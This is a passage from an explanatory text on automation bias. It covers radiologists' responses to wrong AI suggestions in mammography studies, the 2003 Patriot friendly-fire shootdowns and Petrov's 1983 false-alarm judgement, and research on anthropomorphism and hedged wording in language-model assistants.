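A doctor who can predict an alert may still be wrong about what triggers it. The Duke doctor who expected a call after every blood culture believed that the model gave the test too much weight. That may be true, but doctors order blood cultures for patients who seem to be getting worse, and the readings that prompted the test could also have raised the score.

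## Mammogram readers given wrong advice

People who have watched a system for years may learn to predict its alerts without learning to notice the wrong ones. Long experience of the task itself might protect them better against trusting wrong alerts. Mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, are good for testing this because researchers can choose images with known answers and then vary the advice.

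### Ten right suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

Many radiologists report mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). Category 1 means nothing to report and category 2 means a harmless finding. In both cases the woman returns for her next routine mammogram. Category 3 means probably harmless and usually leads to another look after about six months. Category 4 means suspicious and category 5 means very likely cancer, and both normally lead to a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample for testing. (Categories 0 and 6 are for incomplete examinations and cancers already confirmed by biopsy.) Confusing 3 with 4 can therefore change whether a woman has a biopsy, so it matters much more than confusing 1 with 2.

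Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggested categories themselves. The suggestions were right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
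|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct category more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were wrong more than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

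The inexperienced group rejected about 20% of the right suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, they gave the correct category 20% of the time, so they rejected at least 20% of the wrong suggestions, and more if they sometimes replaced one wrong category with another. They may have hardly been able to tell good suggestions from bad. The very experienced group rejected 18% of the right suggestions and at least 45% of the wrong ones, so they could tell the difference, though not reliably.

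The drop from 80% to 20% overstates the harm done by wrong advice. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so part of the gap may come from right advice raising their scores. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists working alone chose the same category as two experts in 47% of readings and came within one category in 89%. If Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists would also have scored about 47% alone, right suggestions raised their score by 33 points and wrong ones lowered it by 27. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different readers and images.

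The first ten suggestions also gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system. Someone who started with no idea how accurate it was, and saw it get ten out of ten, could reasonably have expected it to be right about 92% of the time:

(10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) ≈ 0.92

It was then right only 70% of the time. A system with that accuracy has about a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right. The radiologists' trust may therefore have matched the record they had seen, although they could also have checked each mammogram more carefully.

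Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can be swayed, but not how often this happens at work. In a Milan study that also used deliberately wrong advice, readers followed it in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

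### Who changes their mind

A better way to measure the harm is to record what people think before they see the advice. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did this in 2021 with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, who looked for injuries and disease on X-rays of hands and arms. Each participant judged three examinations, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the software, and finally the software's verdict with a confidence percentage. The software was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

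Students said the verdict changed their minds 33% of the time, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers. Correct advice helped both groups about equally, but wrong advice hurt the students more.

| Change in accuracy after all the AI feedback | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| Software wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |

With so few examinations, the difference between the groups' losses could be due to chance. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on mobile phones, which may have made them less sure of their own judgement.

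Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that showing the probability of each output might reduce automation bias. That would help only if the software were usually right when it showed a high percentage. In Rainey's study, one of the software's wrong answers had a confidence of 99.3%.

The trainees in Cîrlig's study also rated every breast before and after seeing AI output. They changed 216 of 2,230 ratings (9.7%), and 61% of those changes were towards the experts' ratings while 37% were away from them. More often, they kept the rating and changed only their confidence, usually raising it. Asked why, they mostly said they trusted the AI over their first judgement. But the study had no group that looked again without AI, and a second look alone might have changed some ratings and raised confidence.

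Experience seems to protect best against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on brain scans. When software wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each group contributed only 30 such ratings, but the result makes sense. One false alarm marked a harmless widening where a small artery branches off, which a reader who has seen many could recognise on a second look. When software misses something, the reader has no particular place to look again.

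### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Long before current AI systems, hospitals used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the reader to examine. These alerts are called prompts. One product, R2 ImageChecker, reportedly marked about 90% of cancers, but it placed about two prompts on the average case. In a British trial, 50 professionals read 180 mammograms both with and without its prompts, and on average the prompts made no significant difference.

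That trial contained few cancers that the software had missed. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a set of 60 cases that included 30 cancers, 20 of which had no prompt in the right place. The researchers made the set look like those in the earlier trial so that readers would not notice how much worse the software was doing. On average, the 20 readers who saw the prompts recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. Nineteen others who read the same mammograms without prompts recalled significantly more, and the difference was greatest for cancers the software had missed. However, the researchers had not assigned readers to the groups at random, so the second group may have been better at reading mammograms.

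Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided that problem by testing the same people with and without a current AI product. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again with AI six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. Despite the readers' experience, their median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI.

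An eye-tracker showed that readers also looked at fewer points per second on these cases, but the rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole loss. Another result suggests readers had become stricter about whom to recall. On 14 cancer-free cases with false prompts, they correctly cleared 39% with AI, compared with 21% without it. One such mammogram, shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, had three false prompts with scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did so with AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. However, the AI reading always came second, so readers may also have become stricter for other reasons.

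### Why a missing prompt leads to a missed cancer

When the software misses a cancer, a reader could miss it too because they search unmarked areas less. According to Alberdi and colleagues, the reader may instead notice the cancer but require stronger evidence before recalling the woman. One practical reason to be stricter is that a clinic can examine only so many women. If prompts lead readers to recall some extra women, they must recall fewer others.

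A reader may also take the lack of a prompt as a sign that a mammogram is normal, much as a security analyst may check less after a "benign" verdict. Under the instructions for R2 ImageChecker, readers were supposed to use prompts only to find things they had overlooked, and never to cancel a recall because the software had marked nothing.

Ignoring the lack of a prompt would be hard, because it can be real evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a faint shadow has a 4% chance of being cancer, and recalls women whose chance is at least 2%. The software marks 90% of cancers and 5% of harmless shadows. If it leaves this one unmarked, the odds become:

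(4 ÷ 96) × (10 ÷ 95) ≈ 0.0044

That is a chance of about 0.4%, so the reader doesn't recall the woman. But the software may mark far fewer of the faint cancers than of the obvious ones. If it marks only half of the faint ones, the chance is still 2.1% and the reader should recall her. The reader mistakenly applies the software's average detection rate to an unusually difficult case.

In a later analysis of the British trial, Alberdi's group found that the software tended to miss the cancers that readers also found difficult. The lack of a prompt was therefore least informative in the cases where readers most needed help.

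### Why the best readers may lose most

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked again at the British trial to see whether its average concealed different effects on different readers. They measured each reader's skill without prompts as:

skill = share of women with cancer recalled − share of women without cancer recalled

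A perfect reader scores 1, and one who recalls women at random scores 0. The trial's readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers also measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without prompts.

Prompts raised the detection rate for the 45 easier cancers by an estimated 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less skilled readers, or about 32 more correct decisions in 1,980. They lowered the rate for the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points among the six most skilled readers, or about 13 fewer correct decisions in 90. Effects like these are easy to miss across all 3,000 decisions about cancers in the trial.

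A plausible reason is that weaker readers sometimes overlook an easy cancer, and a prompt makes them look again. The best readers find nearly all the easy cancers anyway, so prompts help them little. They also detect some difficult cancers from faint signs, and could miss those if the lack of a prompt makes them doubt what they see. The lack of a prompt makes no difference to a reader who would have missed the same cancer alone.

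The estimate for the best readers is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 25.7 points. The researchers also chose the cutoffs for grouping readers and cancers after seeing the data. People selected for doing unusually well once tend to do slightly worse the next time, with or without prompts, though Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little effect on their result.

The gain for weaker readers has some recent support. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study that reported that AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. The study appeared in *Radiology* a week after the journal published Taib's full results in July 2026.

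These results are compatible with Dratsch's finding that experience offers some protection, because a skilled reader can lose the most accuracy from bad advice and still be more accurate than everyone else. His very experienced radiologists gave more correct answers than the others when the advice was wrong, but nobody knows how well they would have done without advice.

### How a screening programme can still gain

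The best evidence on real screening comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two people. Sánchez gives these results:

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
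| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme, so it does not show how the software affected individual readers. Some readers could have missed cancers because of the software even though the programme as a whole found more.

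A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that prompts raise readers' detection rate by 10 points for cancers the software marks, and lower it by 32 points, as in Taib's experiment, for cancers it leaves unmarked. The 10 points are an assumption, and the 32 are probably too high for ordinary screening. Then:

change in cancers found = (marked cancers × 0.10) − (unmarked cancers × 0.32)

| Unmarked, of every 1,000 cancers | Extra cancers found | Cancers lost | Net change |
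|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 16 | +79 |
| 100 | 90 | 32 | +58 |
| 240 | 76 | 77 | about 0 |
| 350 | 65 | 112 | −47 |

The last row has the same share of unmarked cancers as Taib's test set, which the researchers had deliberately filled with the software's mistakes. Readers who react to prompts in the same way would find fewer cancers in that test but more in a programme whose software marks 90% of cancers. Even looking less at unmarked areas can help on average. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), AI support led radiologists to spend more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their overall accuracy improved.

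Alberdi and colleagues warn, however, that a computer aid can lower the average patient's risk while raising it for a particular age or ethnic group. MASAI's overall results can't rule that out.

MASAI also does not show how much the extra detection helps patients. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings, and that second difference could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them earlier may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of such harmless cancers).

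The history of CAD is another reason for caution. Pesapane, a breast radiologist, writes that American hospitals adopted it widely, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit. He advises radiologists to form their own opinion before looking at the AI output. That is sensible but may not be enough, because readers in the British CAD trial were told to study the films before looking at the prompts, and Povyakalo and colleagues still found signs of harm among the best of them. A reader who knows that prompts are coming can put off a difficult decision until they appear.

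Regular use of AI might also weaken the skill that protects experienced readers. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who looked for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, during bowel examinations. Before the centres introduced AI, these doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study compared only the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

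## Patriot missile crews in 2003, and an early-warning officer in 1983

A radiologist who doubts a prompt can look at the mammogram again, but an air-defence crew may have a minute or less to decide and no other evidence to check. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews of the Patriot, a system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, twice hit aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen. In 1983, a Soviet officer received a warning of an American nuclear attack and reported it as false. The crews seem to have trusted their system too much and the officer seems to have judged well, but they also had very different equipment, orders and information.

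### From a track to a symbol

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which a small crew controls them. The radar follows each flying object as a track. Software classifies the track by speed, path and height, as FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* explains. The track may be an aircraft, a ballistic missile (which climbs high and falls on its target) or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal and so threatens the crew's own battery.

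The software also uses IFF (identification friend or foe). The battery sends a radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft automatically answers with a code. The software treats the lack of an answer as a sign of a hostile missile, although a friendly aircraft's equipment may have failed.

The crew see the software's classification as a symbol on a screen. A captain who commanded a Patriot battery told FlightGlobal that crews were not allowed to fire at an unidentified aircraft in a safe corridor, even if its IFF had failed. But this rule presumably protected an aircraft only if the software had classified it as one. Once the symbol showed a missile heading for the battery, the rules for self-defence applied.

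In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it; in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit. Hawley, an army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, says the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but ballistic missiles move too fast for people to handle every step. Crews therefore switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War, and its apparent success convinced the Army.

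Some of that success was an illusion. Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day* describes a battery that fired two Patriots and seemed to have made the first wartime interception of a ballistic missile. It became clear only after the war that there had been no missile. People on the ground saw no missile land, just as they would have after a real interception, so a false alarm could add to the system's good reputation.

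### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 17,900 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft, killing both men on board.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal, got no answer and fired, which complied with their rules of engagement.

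The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available around the world. The Tornado met them as it started its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado did not answer because its IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. Ground staff had found the equipment working before engine start, but the Board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. Some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for a failed IFF.

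The battery's own IFF could check the encrypted code, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The Board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. That would be true only if the Tornado could still have answered in Mode 1, and a power failure may have disabled both modes.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link to show them what other units saw. The Board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

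According to the Board, the crew had about one minute to decide, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. A minute would have been long enough for someone to ask the neighbouring battery what it saw, but in ten seconds the crew could do little except accept or reject the symbol.

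### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which was supposed to give people time for a second look.

On 2 April a Patriot missile nevertheless shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery reported a missile heading towards it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

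Agreement between two batteries is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each battery mistakes one in 1,000 friendly tracks for a missile. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same track once in a million tracks. If a single flaw in their shared software causes both errors, they will be wrong together once in 1,000 tracks, and the second report adds no evidence.

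Hawley's 2017 account of the same event differs. In his version, radio interference made the software report a ballistic missile where there was none. The officer directing the battle from the command centre wanted to prepare to fire if necessary, and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once. The missile's own seeker then searched for a target and found the F/A-18.

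The published evidence does not settle which account is right. Hawley himself wrote in 2007 that the software had misclassified the aircraft, and Central Command's summary did not explain how anyone could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile. The difference affects what the case shows about trust. In Central Command's account, people believed a false alert and acted on it. In Hawley's later account, the officer was trying to keep the decision open but did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries would fire automatically, so less trust in the alert might not have prevented the firing.

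### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three shortfalls behind the shootdowns. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Air-defence units did not share what they saw, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedures were also largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

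With so few real missiles, even a very accurate classifier can produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose that the software recognises all nine missiles and wrongly labels a fraction *f* of the friendly flights as missiles. Then:

share of missile labels that are true = 9 ÷ (9 + 41,000 × *f*)

| Friendly flights labelled as missiles | False labels | Share of missile labels that are true |
|---|---|---|
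| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | less than 1 | 96% |

This calculation is generous because it assumes the software has only one chance to misclassify each flight. The Defense Science Board points out that 60 batteries could together observe these aircraft millions of times.

American crews fired at 11 tracks and were right about nine of them (82%). This figure leaves out any false missile labels that crews rejected, so it doesn't measure how often the labels were true. CBS-11 News (2004), a Texas television station that had a reporter with a Patriot battery, claimed to have evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. If crews saw many such tracks and fired at only two, they were far from trusting the software blindly, but if they saw hardly any, they had little chance to learn when to doubt it.

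All nine successes were against ballistic missiles. The Tornado was the only track that American crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile, so the successes are not evidence of how reliable that label was. It was only the third night of the war, and the crew had little wartime experience of any kind.

In his 2007 report, Hawley traces the causes further back. Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Later upgrades did not fully fix this, and the crews' training did not cover it. Patriot's developers assumed that operators would catch the errors but did not test whether they could. The Army put inexperienced people in key positions, drilled them in fixed routines, and taught them to react quickly and trust the system without question. Hawley calls the result automation bias. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, which gives him some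 stake in this explanation, but he also blames his own colleagues for missing the problem.

### How much does overtrust explain?

The Board of Inquiry lists eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. Four kinds of cause cover most of them:

| Cause | What went wrong | Would a change have saved the Tornado? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification rule | The criteria were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft | Probably, if narrower criteria excluded it |
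| Identification equipment | The Tornado's IFF failed without a warning | Yes, if it had answered in Mode 4 |
| Links to other units | The crew could not see the wider picture | More likely than not, in the Board's view |
| The crew's judgement | They fired before the track changed | Probably, if they had waited |

Any one of these changes might have prevented the accident, so it makes no sense to attribute a percentage of it to overtrust. Overtrust belongs in the last row. The crew's trust meets the definition of overtrust because it exceeded what the software could do. But they had been given little reason to doubt the software, and their training had not covered how to recognise a false alarm.

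Even with perfectly calibrated trust in the system, the crews might still have shot down the aircraft. Suppose a crew know that 69% of missile labels are correct, as in the middle row of the earlier table, and think that losing their battery would be as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. If they must decide at once, they should fire, and they will be wrong nearly one time in three. To do better, they need more information or more time.

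This is why some researchers object to explanations that focus on the operators. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of military accidents that includes the Patriot shootdowns, argues that decisions made years earlier by procurement officials and contractors set the users up to fail. Investigators can overlook those decisions if they count software as faulty only when it violates its specification. The Patriot software that classified the Tornado as a missile may have met its specification, since the aircraft fit the criteria.

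Ding describes an earlier case in which a Patriot battery missed a real missile. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Patriot's software tracked less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the system running that long. Nobody had told the crew what to watch for, so telling them to be more careful would not have helped.

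The charge that "overtrust" shifts blame onto operators is fair in some cases. The general who asked Hawley to investigate spoke of the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". According to Hawley, an army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board showed hindsight bias by judging the decision on what it learned later. Central Command's spokeswoman eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

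The Tornado inquiries did not put the blame mainly on the crew. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence. But it mentions only one cause for the mistaken identification, the failed equipment on the British aircraft. The British summary lists that failure along with Patriot's criteria, rules, training and procedures. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Organisations can evidently shift blame onto one another as well as onto operators.

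Dropping the word "overtrust" would also have a drawback, since people can sometimes change how they use a system faster than they can change the system itself. Hawley reports that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong and teaches crews how to question its classifications. But it has not lengthened their training much, and crews still made similar mistakes in later tests, especially in situations they had not practised.

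After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This prevented false alarms from killing anyone. But Hawley says there is often too little time to ask for permission when a ballistic missile is on its way, so the rule could have let a real missile through, although no more came.

Some of the same organisational problems contributed to a more recent shootdown with a different system. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and missed a second by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Both airmen in the first aircraft ejected and survived. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* says the Navy blamed a lack of joint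 training between the ship and its strike group, poor cohesion across the group, and too little "forceful backup", in which colleagues challenge a doubtful decision.

### Petrov and the five missiles

In September 1983 the Soviet Union was on alert because it feared retaliation. Three weeks earlier its forces had shot down a South Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* recounts that just after midnight on 26 September, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported an American missile launch.

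The duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. The system reported one missile and then four more. Petrov's job was to assess the warning and pass it to his superiors, who would advise the country's leaders on whether to retaliate. He told them it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors, which were designed to detect the heat of a rocket engine.

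In interviews years later, Petrov said he judged the alert false mainly because five missiles were too few for an American attack, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar had not detected any missiles. He also mentioned a gut feeling and said he had not been certain. He gave these reasons after he knew the alert was false, so they may sound more decisive than they were that night.

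His point about the number of missiles was mainly an assumption about the enemy. Petrov had learned to expect a massive first strike, intended to destroy Soviet missiles before anyone could launch them. A small warning then suggests a fault, but how strongly depends on how often a real attack would look small. Suppose that an officer first thinks a real attack and a fault are equally likely, and that half of all faults would show five missiles or fewer. If only 2% of real attacks would look that small, the chance of a real attack falls to about 4%:

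(0.02 ÷ 0.5) = 0.04, or odds of 1 to 25

If 20% of real attacks would look that small, the chance is still about 29%. An accidental launch, a limited strike on Moscow's command centres or a satellite that saw only part of a larger attack could each have produced a count of five. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers dismissed small attacks could also have launched one on purpose, much as the Olympic Destroyer attackers exploited what analysts expected to see.

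Oko's newness, by contrast, was evidence about its reliability. A warning from equipment that engineers have not finished testing deserves less trust than one from equipment with a long record. But Oko was just as new whether or not missiles were coming, so its newness could not help the officer tell a false alarm from a real attack. On its own, it would have justified dismissing every warning Oko gave, including a true one.

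Ground radar offered an independent check because it detects missiles in a different way. Sunlight on clouds could fool a heat sensor in space but would not produce a missile on a radar screen. However, ground radar can detect a missile only after it has risen above the horizon, and one launched from the United States takes about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union. For the first part of the flight, the radar would have shown nothing even in a real attack. The lack of a radar detection was therefore a weak reason for Petrov to doubt the alert in the first few minutes and became a strong one only later.

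In a real attack with five missiles, Petrov's first two reasons would therefore still have led him to report a false alarm. The radar could have corrected him, but his superiors would have had much less time to respond. His intuition also deserved limited trust by itself, because he could not have practiced on real nuclear attacks. Still, his decision was not a bad one, because a false report of an attack could have started a nuclear war, while the radar could still have revealed the missiles if he had mistakenly reported a false alarm.

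The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado could not have used most of this reasoning. One missile is a plausible number for an attack on a radar, so the count gave them no reason for doubt. They had no data link to check the symbol on their screen against another sensor. They could have doubted the software, as Petrov doubted Oko, but the Army had trained them to trust it. If they had waited and the missile had been real, it might have destroyed their radar before they could correct the mistake.

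## Language-model assistants, and treating a system as if it had a mind

A security analyst today may get a verdict with several paragraphs of reasoning, written by a language model in sentences such as "I found no related activity", whereas a Patriot crew saw only a symbol on a screen. People complained about stubborn cars and moody computers long before such software existed, and psychologists have studied why. It is harder to find out whether treating an assistant as if it had a mind leads analysts to trust it too much, because software that writes like a person is usually also fluent, often right and quicker than working by hand. Any of these qualities could make people follow it.

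### Why people see minds in machines

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that three factors determine how readily people anthropomorphise something. The first is knowledge. People know more about themselves and one another than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things, especially things that look or move like a person. They do this less once they learn how the thing works. The second is the need for company, and lonely people ascribe more human traits to pets and gadgets. The third is people's wish to understand, predict and control their surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Someone who can't work out why a machine behaves as it does can at least explain it by what the machine "wants". Harris (2020) adds that this restores some sense of control over a faulty machine, because its supposed motives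 suggest what it will do next.

*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people ascribe more mind to things that seem unpredictable. Earlier evidence had been open to other explanations. For example, people had rated an unpredictable dog as more humanlike than a predictable one, but the two dogs could have differed in other ways. Waytz and colleagues therefore varied how unpredictable a thing seemed, and people ascribed more mind to it when it seemed less predictable. People also ascribed more mind to a thing when they were rewarded for predicting its behaviour correctly. In the final experiment, treating a thing as humanlike made it seem easier to understand and predict, although a person can feel that a machine makes sense without predicting it any better.

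These findings suggest that a hidden rule could encourage anthropomorphism. An analyst who can't see why an alert fired, but has a strong reason to want to know, may explain it as "the system suspects this user". An analyst who can read the rule, such as "more than twenty failed logins in five minutes", doesn't need that explanation. However, Waytz and colleagues note that people may make sense of a thing in other ways if they have a more suitable concept for it. Security analysts have several, such as a badly set threshold or a faulty log.

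The 2010 experiments did not test alerts, so applying their results to alerts with hidden rules is an extrapolation. A direct test would show analysts the same alerts with and without the rule behind them, and measure how much mind they attribute to the software and how often they follow its wrong alerts. The second measure is needed because unpredictability makes people see more mind in a machine but is also a good reason to trust it less.

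### Speaking of a mind and believing in one

An analyst who says "it thinks this is malware" may mean only that a score passed a threshold. Waytz and colleagues place such beliefs on a continuum from weak metaphor to firm conviction, and expect unpredictability to affect both ends alike. Their brain scans showed activity similar to that seen when people think about other people's minds. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley says this suggests that seeing a mind in an object "may not be mere metaphor". But the scans are weak evidence of belief, because people can think about a fictional character's motives without believing that the character exists.

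People's expectations of a system are a better guide than their words to whether they treat it as if it had a mind. Someone who believes that an assistant understands its work might expect it to mention anything odd it came across, or to remember yesterday's correction. If the software can't do this, that person will skip checks that are still necessary. A colleague who says "understands" only as shorthand will keep checking.

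Believing that a system has a mind may also affect who takes responsibility. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010), in *Social Cognition Unbound*, write that seeing something as humanlike affects whether people let it influence them and whether they hold it accountable. An analyst who thinks of the software as a colleague may feel that it shares responsibility for closing an alert, although only the analyst can answer for that decision.

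### A car with a name and a voice

*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) used a driving simulator to test whether humanlike features increase trust. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and a third had a similar self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust*, people in the humanlike car reported more trust, stayed calmer in a simulated accident, as measured by heart rate, and blamed the car less for it. Epley told Behavioral Scientist that a General Motors grant supported the research.

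The name and voice did not make the car drive better, but the extra trust was not necessarily overtrust. If people trusted the plain car too little, these features may have brought their trust closer to what the car could do. To find out whether humanlike features cause overtrust, researchers need to see what happens when the machine starts making mistakes.

In *Almost Human* (2016), De Visser, Monfort and colleagues gave participants advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and gradually made the advice less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike. This looks like a route to overtrust, because trust was slow to follow the drop in reliability. The differences largely disappeared when the advisers used humanlike ways of repairing trust after a mistake.

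Much of the other evidence comes from studies of robots. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect overall, mostly on how people perceived the robots, but did not improve performance on tasks. These results may not apply to written alerts, since a robot with a face is very different from a paragraph of text about a suspicious login.

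### How wording changes what people accept

The wording of a language model's answer can change how human and how certain it sounds. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

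A sentence that sounds human can reduce overtrust, at least when it expresses doubt. It is less clear whether the word "I" made the difference, because a significant result for one wording and a non-significant result for the other do not show that the two wordings differ. Hedging helps only if the software hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. A likelihood alarm meets that condition if its grades come from accurate scores, but a language model can write "I'm not sure" without basing it on such a score.

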